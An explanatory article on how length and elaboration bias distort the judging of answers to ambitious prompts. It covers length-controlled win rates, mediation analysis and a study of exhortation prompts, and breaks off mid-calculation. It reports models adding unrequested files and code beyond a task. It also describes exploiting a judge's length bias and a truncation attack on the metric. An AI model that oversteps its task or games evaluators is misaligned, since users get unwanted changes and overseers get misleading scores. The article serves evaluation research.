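# Length and Elaboration Bias in Judging the Results of Ambitious Prompts

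## Ambitious prompts and why their results are hard to judge

An ambitious prompt asks a language model for more or better work than the basic task requires, for example by saying "be thorough" or "give it your all". Models usually respond with longer answers, and the people and programs that rate answers often prefer longer ones. So when an ambitious prompt earns a higher rating, we can't tell from the rating alone whether the work improved or only got longer. Length bias is a judge's preference for a longer answer beyond what its content justifies. It is hard to identify, largely because someone has to decide how much preference the content justifies.

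### Official advice, and the warnings beside it

Asking for more is standard advice from model developers. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its main guide for developers building on Claude, gives the example prompt "Create an analytics dashboard" (a screen of charts and figures). The improved version adds "Include as many relevant features and interactions as possible" and "Go beyond the basics to create a fully-featured implementation." Anthropic labels the original prompt "less effective" and the longer one "more effective".

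As of December 2026, the pair of prompts appears twice in the guide. The second time, among tips for moving from older models, Anthropic recommends adding phrases that push Claude to increase the "quality and detail" of its output. Quality and detail are different things, and the guide includes no measurement of either for the two dashboards. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025) labels the same prompts "Vague" and "Explicit", which describe the prompts rather than the results. It also suggests the phrase "go beyond the basics" as a fix for generic answers.

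Other vendors provide similar wording. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers an instruction not to stop at a partial or "helpful enough" solution, mainly because the GPT-6 Astra model tends to pause and ask questions when users expect it to continue. Google's *Prompt design strategies* includes a sample instruction to answer every question comprehensively unless the user asks for brevity.

The same companies now warn about excess. Anthropic cautions that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer by creating extra files, adding needless abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody requested. It advises developers whose old prompts pushed for thoroughness to tone them down for the 4.6 models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 writes longer answers than earlier Opus models, and often longer files too. The guide suggests an instruction against "filler sections, redundant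 summaries, or boilerplate". OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra leans toward detailed, formatted responses and sometimes runs broader tests than a small coding job needs.

This is consistent with the dashboard advice, since a developer who wants extras can still ask for them. But it suggests that an ambitious prompt may now strengthen a tendency the model already has, so a benefit seen with an older, terser model may not carry over.

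In *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic warns that the model, when asked to build an open-ended feature, sometimes fixes nearby code or commits more test files than the change warrants. In testing, an instruction to leave out such extras and mention them in the summary instead reduced them substantially "with no measurable change in task success". Much of the extra work in this setting therefore did not improve the measured result, though Anthropic gives no figures, and a measure of task success could miss the value of a bug fixed in passing.

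### Why different requests lengthen answers

An exhortation, such as "Give it your all" or the "think outside the box" in Anthropic's sample prompt for web design, urges effort without naming any extra content. It doesn't require a longer answer. A model could respond by checking its arithmetic or dropping a weak idea, which might even shorten the answer. Anthropic reports that telling Claude to "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a hand-written plan does, and this reasoning happens before the visible answer begins.

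When urging a model to do better makes its answer longer, the model has in effect treated "better" as "more". Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as matching the length of its response to the complexity of the task, so urgent wording may lengthen the answer by making a simple task look complex.

A scope demand asks for more parts, features, detail or coverage, so meeting it requires a longer result. A dashboard with fifteen charts takes more code than one with three, and a model that kept the code short would not follow the prompt.

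A plain request for detail, like Google's instruction to answer comprehensively, is the mildest scope demand. It calls for a deeper answer to the same question, so the added length comes from explanation and examples, but it does not call for special effort.

The dashboard prompt mixes scope demands with exhortation. The first added sentence is a scope demand, and the second combines an exhortation ("go beyond the basics") with another scope demand ("fully-featured"). Someone who ran the prompt with and without the added sentences and preferred the dashboard from the longer version could not tell whether the exhortation had any effect.

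The longer prompt also changes the standard for a good answer. Twenty features may be clutter in response to "Create an analytics dashboard", but they are close to what the user requests in the longer prompt. A judge who sees only the short prompt should penalize some of those features, while one who sees the longer prompt should penalize a plain dashboard for lacking them. People comparing prompts have to decide which request the judge will see before scoring begins.

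### How judges score open-ended answers

A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but an essay or a piece of advice has no answer key, so scoring it requires judgment.

In human pairwise choice, a person reads two answers to the same request, ideally without knowing which system wrote which, and picks the better one. An AI judge is a language model that follows written instructions to make the same choice or to score each answer.

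A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points. A rubric for a dashboard might give two points for a working date filter and one for an export button. A human or AI grader checks the answer against each criterion and adds up the points.

A reward model turns past human choices into an automatic score, which developers then use in training other models. In the standard set-up it gives each answer a number *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

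P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices that real raters made. The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons. If raters chose the longer answers, for good reasons or bad, the reward model can fit their choices by giving longer answers higher scores, and models trained on those scores will then tend to write longer answers.

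A Google manual gives an example in which an AI model is asked to choose the better of two explanations of how snow forms, one 34 words long and the other eight. The model picks the longer one, and its stated reason is that it gives more detail on the process. When Google puts two worked examples before the same question, each marking the shorter explanation as correct, the model switches to the eight-word version. This single example doesn't show how often judges behave this way, but it shows that the instructions to a judge can reverse a preference for detail. The first choice was not obviously a mistake, because the longer explanation includes a step that the shorter one leaves out, in which ice crystals combine and grow as they fall.

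The usual summary of many such choices is the win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which the judge prefers one system's answer. Take an invented case. A researcher gives a model 100 tasks twice, once with a bare prompt and once with an ambitious one, and a judge picks the better answer in each pair. The ambitious prompt's answer wins 65 times, so its win rate is 65%. A rate of 50% would mean no overall preference. (Where judges may declare a tie, researchers often count it as half a win.)

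This figure gives a faint preference the same weight as a strong one, and it doesn't account for length. Suppose the ambitious prompt produced the longer answer in 80 of the pairs and won 58 of those, or 72.5%. In the other 20 pairs, where its answer was no longer than the other one, it won only seven, or 35%. Length bias may explain the gap, but it may also be that on those 20 tasks the model had nothing useful to add, or stopped early and did poor work.

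### One question, three answers

Length is the number of words (or of tokens, the word fragments that models process). Elaboration is added detail, structure, examples or features, whether or not they help the reader. Padding is added words with no new useful content. Coverage is how many of the things a good answer should contain are present.

Suppose a good answer to the question "Why do we have leap years?" should contain three facts: a year is about a quarter of a day longer than 365 days, an extra day every four years corrects for this, and some century years are exceptions.

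| Answer | Text | Words | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | A year lasts about 365¼ days, so an extra day every four years keeps the calendar in step with the seasons. | 21 | 2 of 3 |
| Padded | Great question, and one that many people ask! A year lasts about 365¼ days, so an extra day every four years keeps the calendar in step with the seasons. In other words, leap years exist so that the calendar can stay accurate. | 42 | 2 of 3 |
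| Full | A year lasts about 365¼ days, so an extra day every four years keeps the calendar in step with the seasons. The true figure is slightly lower, so century years such as 1900 skip the extra day unless they divide by 400. | 42 | 3 of 3 |

The padded and full answers are both twice as long as the short one, but only the full answer covers more. Its second sentence is elaboration that raises coverage. A sentence on Julius Caesar, who introduced the four-year rule, would also be elaboration, but it would raise coverage only if the list of required content included him. Coverage always depends on such a list, and reasonable people will write different ones.

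Vendors face the same question when they advise on brevity. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* includes sample wording for the earlier GPT-5.6 model that tells it to keep every required fact, decision, caveat and next step, and to trim introductions, repetition, generic reassurance and optional background first. Most of the items to trim are clearly padding, but optional background is harder to classify because it can contain the answer a particular reader needs.

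Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* offers a stricter test, which is to drop details that would not change what the reader does next. By that test, a writer could omit the leap-year rule about century years because it doesn't take effect again until 2100, but a student who wants to understand the calendar would still want it.

### Three explanations of a higher rating

Suppose again that the ambitious prompt wins 65% of comparisons against the bare one. Three competing explanations may each account for part of the margin.

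The first possibility is length bias in the strict sense, where the judge rewards length itself because a long answer looks like a sign of effort or knowledge. If so, the judge should prefer the padded answer on leap years to the short one, even though a reader learns nothing more from the padding.

The second explanation is that the longer answer covers more and the judge rewards the coverage. If so, the full answer should beat the short one, but the padded answer should not. The full answer deserves its higher rating if the reader wanted the extra content. The exhortation deserves only modest credit, though, because a scope demand that named the missing content might have produced the same answer.

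The third possibility is that the answer would be better even at equal length, because the prompt led the model to reason more carefully, catch an error or choose better material. People who write "give it your all" presumably hope for this. It seems plausible because how much a model thinks and how much it writes can vary separately. Anthropic notes that the effort setting on Claude Opus 5 controls how much the model thinks, and that lowering it does not reliably shorten the visible answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved stronger results in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens. That comparison is between models, so it isn't evidence about prompts, but it does show that better work need not be longer.

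The explanations predict different results in four tests:

| Test | The judge pays for words | The longer answer covers more | The answer is better at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add padding to the bare prompt's answer | Its rating rises | Its rating stays put or falls | Its rating stays put or falls |
| Compare answers of equal length | The advantage disappears | The advantage shrinks or disappears | The advantage survives |
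| Compare answers with equal coverage but unequal length | The longer answer wins | Neither has an advantage | The ambitious prompt's answer wins, even if it is the shorter |
| Check a result that no rater decides | No gain | A gain if the result depends on the added content | A gain |

The most popular of these tests compares answers at equal length, which researchers do in two ways. A length-controlled win rate uses regression to predict what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. A length-matched comparison uses answers that the models produced at similar length. With either method, an advantage that survives is evidence for the third explanation, but one that disappears is harder to interpret because the first two explanations both predict it. A judge who rewards length has no extra length to reward, and an answer that won by covering more may no longer have room to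 do so. The padding test and the equal-coverage test can distinguish these two explanations, as can a result that doesn't depend on a rater's judgment, provided that it depends on the added content.

Matching lengths also tends to change what is being studied. Limiting the ambitious prompt's answer to the length of the bare prompt's answer may cut the content that the ambitious prompt was meant to elicit. Asking for a longer answer to the bare prompt turns it into a request for detail, so the researcher is then comparing two ambitious prompts.

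## Length-controlled win rates: how they work and what they assume

To calculate a length-controlled win rate, a researcher collects a judge's verdicts on many pairs of answers, fits a formula that predicts the verdict partly from the difference in length, and then uses it to predict the verdict for answers of equal length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model.

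Dubois and colleagues wanted to compare models, but their method can also compare prompts. The answers to the ambitious prompt replace the tested model's answers, and the answers to the bare prompt serve as the baseline. The meaning of the resulting win rate depends on how the prompt, content, length and verdict affect one another.

### Length as a mediator

```
Prompt ──► Content ──► Verdict
   │          │           ▲
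   │          ▼           │
   └──────► Length ───────┘
```

Each arrow in this diagram represents a possible causal effect. An ambitious prompt can change the answer's content, which affects the judge's verdict. It can also lengthen the answer without changing the content, for instance when "be thorough" leads the model to repeat its conclusion. Content also affects length. In the leap-year example, the rule about century years added 21 words. The last arrow, from length to verdict, represents length bias.

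Length is therefore a mediator, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines as a variable on the causal path between an exposure (here the prompt) and an outcome (here the verdict). A confounder, by contrast, influences both the exposure and the outcome. If a researcher used the ambitious prompt mostly on hard tasks, difficulty would be a confounder, and adjusting for it would remove an error. Adjusting for a mediator, however, removes part of the prompt's effect. Dubois and colleagues called length an "undesirable" mediator, meaning they wanted that part removed.

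### Total effect and controlled direct effect

Let Y be the score that a judge gives an answer, and let E stand for the average over all tasks. The total effect of the ambitious prompt is

TE = E[Y(ambitious)] − E[Y(bare)]

This is simply how much the score changes when the prompt changes. The controlled direct effect adds the condition that the mediator stays at some fixed level *m*:

CDE(*m*) = E[Y(ambitious, *m*)] − E[Y(bare, *m*)]

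*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains that *m* is the same for the whole population in both conditions. Here, every answer under either prompt would have *m* words.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* illustrates the difference with a birth control pill suspected of causing thrombosis (blood clots). The pill may raise the risk directly, but it also lowers the risk indirectly by preventing pregnancy, which makes thrombosis more likely. The total effect combines the two and could be close to zero even if the pill itself is harmful. The controlled direct effect holds pregnancy fixed, so it includes only the direct harm.

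AlpacaEval's documentation describes the length-controlled win rate as an estimate of a controlled direct effect, with the difference in length as the mediator. The raw win rate corresponds to the total effect.

Someone who wants to know whether an ambitious prompt produced better work needs something between the total effect and the controlled direct effect. The total effect includes whatever the judge awards for length alone. The controlled direct effect leaves that out, but in practice it also leaves out some content. In the diagram, a researcher could set length to any value without changing content, because the arrow runs from content to length and not back. In real text, an editor can cut padding and tighten the phrasing, but any further shortening removes content.

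*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality of an answer into "desirability", such as correctness and consistency, which doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information, which does. If that is right, a correction that removes everything associated with length will remove information too.

The controlled direct effect can also depend on which length the researcher chooses. Suppose a model can't fit the century rule into a 21-word answer about leap years. At 21 words, both prompts produce two of the three facts, so the ambitious prompt has no advantage. At 42 words, the ambitious prompt has an advantage because it produces the third fact, while the bare prompt adds only padding.

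According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect does not give a meaningful causal quantity when exposure and mediator interact in this way. A statement such as "three-quarters of the gain was due to length" therefore assumes that the prompt's own benefit is the same at every length. This is a poor assumption for a scope demand, which asks for content that takes more words.

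### The regression, term by term

In the formula that Dubois and colleagues fit, the chance that the judge prefers the tested model's answer is

P = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

where logistic is the curve that turns a lead in reward-model score into a chance of winning. The three terms inside the brackets add up to a lead for the tested model.

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In a comparison of prompts, it would be whatever the ambitious prompt adds regardless of length.

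The length term starts from ΔL, the length of the tested model's answer minus that of the baseline's. Dividing by *s*, the standard deviation of this difference across the instructions, puts it on a common scale. The tanh function then compresses the result to between −1 and 1, because Dubois and colleagues expected each additional stretch of text to matter less. The coefficient φ sets how strongly the verdict depends on length, and it can differ from model to model.

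In the instruction term, γ_x represents how difficult instruction *x* is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b represents how much the tested model's results vary with that difficulty. For example, a baseline that is unusually good at coding will beat most models on coding tasks. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise.

To get the length-controlled win rate, the researcher sets the length term to zero and averages what remains over all the instructions:

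LC win rate = 100 · E_x[ logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ) ]

A length-controlled win rate still behaves like an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models in a comparison changes a 60% win rate to 40%.

Suppose the model term is 0.1, φ is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. If the tested answer is longer by one standard deviation, the length term is 0.6 × tanh(1), or about 0.46. The total lead is about 0.56, which gives a 64% chance of winning. Without the length term, the lead is 0.1 and the chance is 52.5%. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps.

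| Length gap (standard deviations) | tanh of the gap | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (tested answer shorter) | −0.76 | 41.2% |
| 0 (the length-controlled value) | 0 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 63.6% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 66.3% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 66.8% |

Most of the effect comes from the first standard deviation. The formula uses the difference in length between the two answers, so 500 extra characters count the same whether the baseline's answer is one line or three pages.

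### What the length coefficient picks up

The length correction depends on φ, which is estimated from observational data. Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard together, then fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model. φ therefore comes from comparing instructions on which a model wrote much more than the baseline with instructions on which it wrote about as much or less, not from varying the length of a single answer.

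*Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* lists two requirements for a controlled direct effect: no confounding between exposure and outcome, and none between mediator and outcome. A researcher can meet the first by running both prompts on every task, but the second fails because content influences both the length and the verdict. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), for example, longer answers to a given question scored higher because they covered more of the grading criteria.

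The instruction term can't solve this. *BayesGmed* states the second requirement in terms of variables that are fixed before the exposure. Task difficulty is one such variable, but the content of an answer is not, because the model produces it only after receiving the prompt.

An invented case shows how large the error can be. A researcher tries an ambitious prompt on 100 tasks, using a judge with no length bias. On 50 tasks there is more to say, so the prompt adds 1,000 characters of useful content and wins 80% of the comparisons. On the other 50 there is nothing to add, so the answers stay the same length and win 50%. The raw win rate is 65%. If the two sets of tasks are equally difficult for the baseline, the regression assigns the whole advantage to φ because the longer answers win more often. It then predicts a 50% win rate at equal length, even though the prompt improved half of the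 answers.

The same data could come from a judge who favors padding. If the prompt had added 1,000 useless characters on the first 50 tasks and the judge had picked those answers 80% of the time, the length-controlled rate would again be 50%, and this time it would be right. The regression uses only lengths and verdicts, which are identical in the two cases.

### How the measure performed in 2024

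Dubois and colleagues tested the measure by varying how much the models wrote. They gave each model its usual prompt, a concise version that asked for the shortest answer with all the necessary information, and a verbose version that said "Answer with as much detail as possible". The judge and the baseline were both GPT-4 Turbo, so these results describe models and a judge that are now several generations old.

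| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
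| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The verbose prompt mildly demands more scope, and the GPT-4 Turbo row compares that model with itself. The row is therefore close to the comparison we want, which is between one model's results on the same tasks with and without a request for more. Asking for detail raised the raw win rate by 14.3 points, but the length correction reduced that gain to 1.6 points.

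That is weaker evidence that the gain was mostly length than it seems, because the correction would remove the effect of detail that takes words to provide as well as the effect of padding. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. Claude 2.1 gained 8.7 points from the verbose prompt before the correction and 5.0 after it, while Mixtral's gain of 6.3 points became a loss of 0.5. The points aren't strictly comparable, since the correction also moves each model's starting level, but the correction clearly doesn't always cancel the effect of asking for detail.

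GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers remained 8 points below its standard ones after the correction. The correction may have been too small, or the concise answers may have left out content that would have raised their score, although the model was prompted to include all the necessary information.

Dubois and colleagues treated any change in win rate across the three prompts as a flaw, which they called gameability. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, where a model shouldn't rise because one line of its prompt changed. But it is a poor standard for judging prompts, because asking for detail may improve an answer, and a win rate that never changed would not reflect the improvement.

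The correction also changed the leaderboard rankings. The win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The win rate of a Mistral model trained on preference data, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally gained. The largest falls in rank were among open models trained on human or AI preferences, which fits the suspicion that developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

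Dubois and colleagues checked their method against Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. With length control, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

The higher correlation suggests that the raw measure gave length more weight than human voters did. It doesn't show that the corrected measure is free of length bias, because the votes have length bias too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the Arena ranking changed when its operators controlled for length and formatting. The check also covered only rankings of different models, so it didn't test whether the measure correctly ranks two prompts for the same model.

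Dubois and colleagues compared their regression with two simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate is the simple average of two win rates, one for tasks where the tested answer is longer and one for tasks where it is shorter. In the earlier invented example with a raw win rate of 65%, the length-balanced rate would be about 54%, the average of 72.5% and 35%. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw rate by a function of the average difference in length.

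| Measure | Variation across the three prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gain from the truncation attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The regression did best on the first two tests, though length normalisation came fairly close and was harder to exploit. Length balancing was the weakest, partly because one of its two groups can be very small. If an ambitious prompt lengthens 97 of 100 answers, the other three determine half the score.

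Later work found that win rates could still be manipulated despite the regression. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of one Llama 3 8B model ranged from 23% to 29%, depending only on how long the researchers told it to write. It also argues that many requests have no well-defined expected length. If so, some of the six-point difference may reflect real differences in how well the answers suit the requests. But a researcher who tried several length instructions and reported the best result would still gain an advantage unrelated to the model.

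### The truncation attack

The last column of that table refers to an attack that Dubois and colleagues devised against their own measure. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. This mostly useless set had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a win rate of 25.9% under the simplest form of length control.

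The attack works because shortness and losing are almost perfectly correlated in such a set. The regression attributes the losses to short length and bases its equal-length prediction on the few good answers left intact. But the cut answers lost because they had almost no content, and padding them would not have helped.

To limit this, Dubois and colleagues added regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ. With the penalty, the regression attributes results to the model term first and uses the length term only for what is left over. The attack still produced a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, more than three times the raw rate. They found that the penalty had no perceptible effect on models whose answers nobody had tampered with.

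Someone testing an ambitious prompt is unlikely to cut the bare prompt's answers short on purpose, but a milder version of the problem can arise by accident if a model sometimes stops early or refuses a task. Those answers are both short and bad, and the correction would wrongly attribute some of their poor results to their length.

### Positivity

A regression can estimate what happens at equal length only if it has data at or near equal length. Statisticians call the general requirement positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to AlpacaEval: each model has to produce both long and short answers to show how length affects its win rate. The paper points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, we can't accurately estimate how good they would be at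 the baseline's length.

An ambitious prompt may well create this situation, since many such prompts lengthen nearly every answer. Suppose a prompt adds 1,000 characters on average, with a standard deviation of 300, so that it adds between 700 and 1,300 on about two-thirds of the tasks. The formula divides these gaps by 300 and applies tanh, which gives values between 0.98 and 1.00. The length variable is then nearly constant, and the regression can hardly separate it from the model term, which is constant by design.

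In that case, very different explanations fit the data about equally well. If the ambitious prompt wins 64% of comparisons, the model term could be 0.10 and φ about 0.46, which gives a length-controlled win rate of 52.5%, or the model term could be 0.56 and φ zero, which gives 64%. Because the penalty favours small values of φ, the result would tend toward the second explanation, and the prompt would get credit for a gain that may have come entirely from length.

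The correction removes too much when longer answers win because they contain more useful content, but it may remove too little when nearly all of the answers are longer by a similar margin, so a researcher can't assume that a length-controlled win rate is a cautious estimate.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, and its answers averaged 1,883 characters longer than those of the Llama 3 8B model it started from. Its length-controlled win rate seemed too high given its score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers with known correct ones. They suggested that the failure of positivity might explain the mismatch, but the two benchmarks measure different things, so it could have other causes.

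*MeditronFO* (2026) shows how little the lengths of two models' answers can overlap. It compares several medical language models with the general models they were built from and checks the results on pairs of answers that differ in length by no more than about 20%. For four of the models, only 6 to 50 of the 516 questions had such a pair, so the check had little statistical power.

Three other models had enough overlap in answer length to show a difference. The medical version of Apertus-8B won 75.3% of all comparisons but only 59.5% of those with similar lengths, and the medical version of EuroLLM-22B went from 59.0% to 45.5%, from winning to losing. The study concludes that these results partly reflect length. The medical models may also have had the least to add on the questions where answers were similar in length.

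A researcher can check for overlap before running any regression by counting how many of the ambitious prompt's answers are no longer than the bare prompt's. If there are few, the researcher can create the missing data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose prompting each model for answers of different lengths, and *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) similarly estimates how scores change with length from answers that models gave under several verbosity conditions. This supplies the overlap but does not separate length from content, because a model told to write more will usually add some content too.

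### Use in 2026

Researchers still use the measure, mostly in studies of preference optimisation, a family of methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) and *LSC-DPO* (2026) both make it their primary metric on AlpacaEval, the first because AI judges favour longer responses and the second because this kind of training can lengthen responses.

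The choice between raw and length-controlled win rates can decide which method looks better. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports almost identical raw win rates for models trained with DPO (47.5%) and SimPO (47.4%). The length-controlled rates are 48.2% for DPO and 51.9% for SimPO, whose answers are shorter on average.

However, studies no longer all use the same judge and baseline. That table still uses the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, while *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses GPT-4.1. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) compares its models with text-davinci-003, a baseline that AlpacaEval had replaced by 2024. The regression corrects for length relative to the baseline each study uses, so figures from different studies can't be compared.

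*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge. It warns that its figures aren't comparable with the public leaderboard and that the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena was established only for the original judge and baseline. AlpacaEval reports a standard error of at most 0.26 points for the study's length-controlled rates and up to 1.9 points for its raw rates, which makes the controlled rates look far more precise. But the smaller error describes how well the regression fits and leaves out the uncertainty from sampling these 805 instructions and not others, so the study doesn't use it to compare models.

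The same caution applies to older results. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) lists errors of about 0.8 points for length-controlled win rates and 1.5 for raw ones. If the smaller errors have the same origin, they don't show whether a gain of one or two points would hold on a new set of instructions.

AlpacaEval shows signs of ageing. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's glossary page, the official leaderboard was last updated in December 2024 and includes none of the frontier models released in 2026. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, lists the raw win rate but doesn't support the length-controlled one, according to its *alpaca_eval* page. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses AlpacaEval's 805 instructions but reports only raw win rates, relying on telling the judge not to prefer an answer merely because it is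 longer.

Gains on AlpacaEval may not carry over to other benchmarks. *LSC-DPO* retested older models from the SimPO study on Arena-Hard, which also uses an AI judge, with judging set-ups available in 2026. Every model trained by preference optimisation scored below the model it started from, in contrast to the results on AlpacaEval. Differences in the tasks and judges could explain the reversal as easily as a failure of length control.

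The idea behind the regression is also used outside the benchmark. Arena-Hard's second version controls for length by adding relative length to a similar model of pairwise choices. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports that this control lowers one model's score on hard prompts from 20.40 to 17.30. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses the length term from Dubois and colleagues to check whether AI judges' preference for their own answers is really a preference for a certain length, and finds that the estimates barely change.

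These versions also adjust for length after the fact, so content can still confound them. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares AI judges' scores with human ratings before and after controlling for length, and presents this adjustment as a robustness check rather than a causal analysis.

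## Experiments that change the prompt

An ambitious prompt can change both the content and the length of the answers, even when the tasks are the same. The experiment's result therefore depends on how much longer the answers could get and on what the researcher compares them with.

### An exhortation at the end of the prompt

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) mainly tested whether language models write better when success would bring about an outcome that matches their stated preferences, such as saving a particular species. The prospect of such an outcome made no reliable difference. In a side experiment, Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to try harder, to show that the models could do better work and that the judges would notice.

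The experiment used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, all with reasoning turned off. The models wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and incident postmortems (reports on what went wrong in, say, a software outage), and translated passages from Chinese into English. Both versions of each prompt described a competition in which the winning text would earn funding for a healthcare project at a children's hospital. They differed only in that one ended with an exhortation.

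A companion post, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, gives the wording for essays, which begins "Do not produce a default or merely adequate essay", calls the essay extremely important, and asks for "the maximum care and effort available to you". The comparison prompt already included the competition and the children's hospital, so it was not quite bare.

Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini) compared the texts in both orders and decided by majority vote. They saw the underlying task but not the exhortation, so they judged both texts against the same plain request. For essays, their instructions were to judge only writing quality, meaning clarity, coherence, specificity and argumentative strength. A judge looking for specificity may well reward elaboration.

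Zhou and Ackerman also ran a milder test, in which they ended the prompt by telling the model that it was either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task.

| Task | Win rate with the exhortation | Win rate of "world-class" against "skilled" |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 84.0% | 74.4% |
| Grant abstracts | 80.6% | 60.8% |
| Incident postmortems | 80.7% | 55.1% |
| Translations | 61.8% | 54.4% |
| All four | 76.8% | 61.2% |

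The exhortation's overall win rate has a 95% confidence interval of 71.8% to 81.8%. The exhortation won reliably in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the three exceptions all involved translation.

The 76.8% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. According to the companion post, the researchers chose these four tasks because a strong effort prompt had already improved the results on them. A similar prompt had not improved results on three benchmarks with checkable answers.

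The win rates also leave out ties, which can make a preference look stronger than it was. In the study's main comparison, only 3,865 of 8,400 pairs had a winner. If half of the exhortation pairs also ended in a tie, counting each tie as half a win would lower the 76.8% win rate to about 63%.

### What changed in the writing

The exhorted texts were longer, but not by much.

| Task | Words added | Qualities that improved (in standard deviations) |
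|---|---|---|
| Essays | 17 | Argument depth (0.39), coherence and closure (0.29) |
| Grant abstracts | 14 | Average of seven qualities, including rigor and feasibility (0.68) |
| Incident postmortems | 66 | Concreteness of action items (0.41), specificity about impact (0.37), analysis of how the problem came to light (0.27) |
| Translations | No change large enough to report | Fluency (0.31), structural clarity (0.28) |

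The essay prompt in the companion post sets a length of 250 to 400 words, so 17 extra words make an essay roughly 4% to 7% longer. A judge would need a very strong length bias for that increase alone to produce an 84% win rate.

The difference in length varied widely between pairs, however. The average of 17 words is 0.46 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 37 words. If the differences follow a bell curve, the exhorted essay was not longer than the other essay in about a third of the pairs. A regression needs this overlap in length, which would also allow a simpler check, counting how often the exhorted essay won when it was shorter. Zhou and Ackerman report neither figure.

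The table's estimates for the other measurements do adjust for the difference in word count. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared up to 120 pairs of texts per task on each quality without being told which prompt produced which text. After the adjustment, the exhorted essays still had deeper arguments, which is some of the best evidence that an exhortation can improve an answer at equal length.

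But the evidence still comes from an AI judge, which may share the panel's tastes. The essays written from the exhorting prompts also used about ten more rare words per thousand. A model that takes rare words as a sign of thought might report deeper arguments when only the vocabulary had changed.

### Why the gain can't be divided

Zhou and Ackerman also report how strongly each feature went along with the panel's preference. For essays, an increase of one standard deviation in word count went with a rise of 0.20 in the panel's score, and the same increase in argument depth went with a rise of 0.12. It is tempting to multiply these by the changes that the exhortation produced:

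Words: 0.46 × 0.20 ≈ 0.09

Argument depth: 0.39 × 0.12 ≈ 0.05

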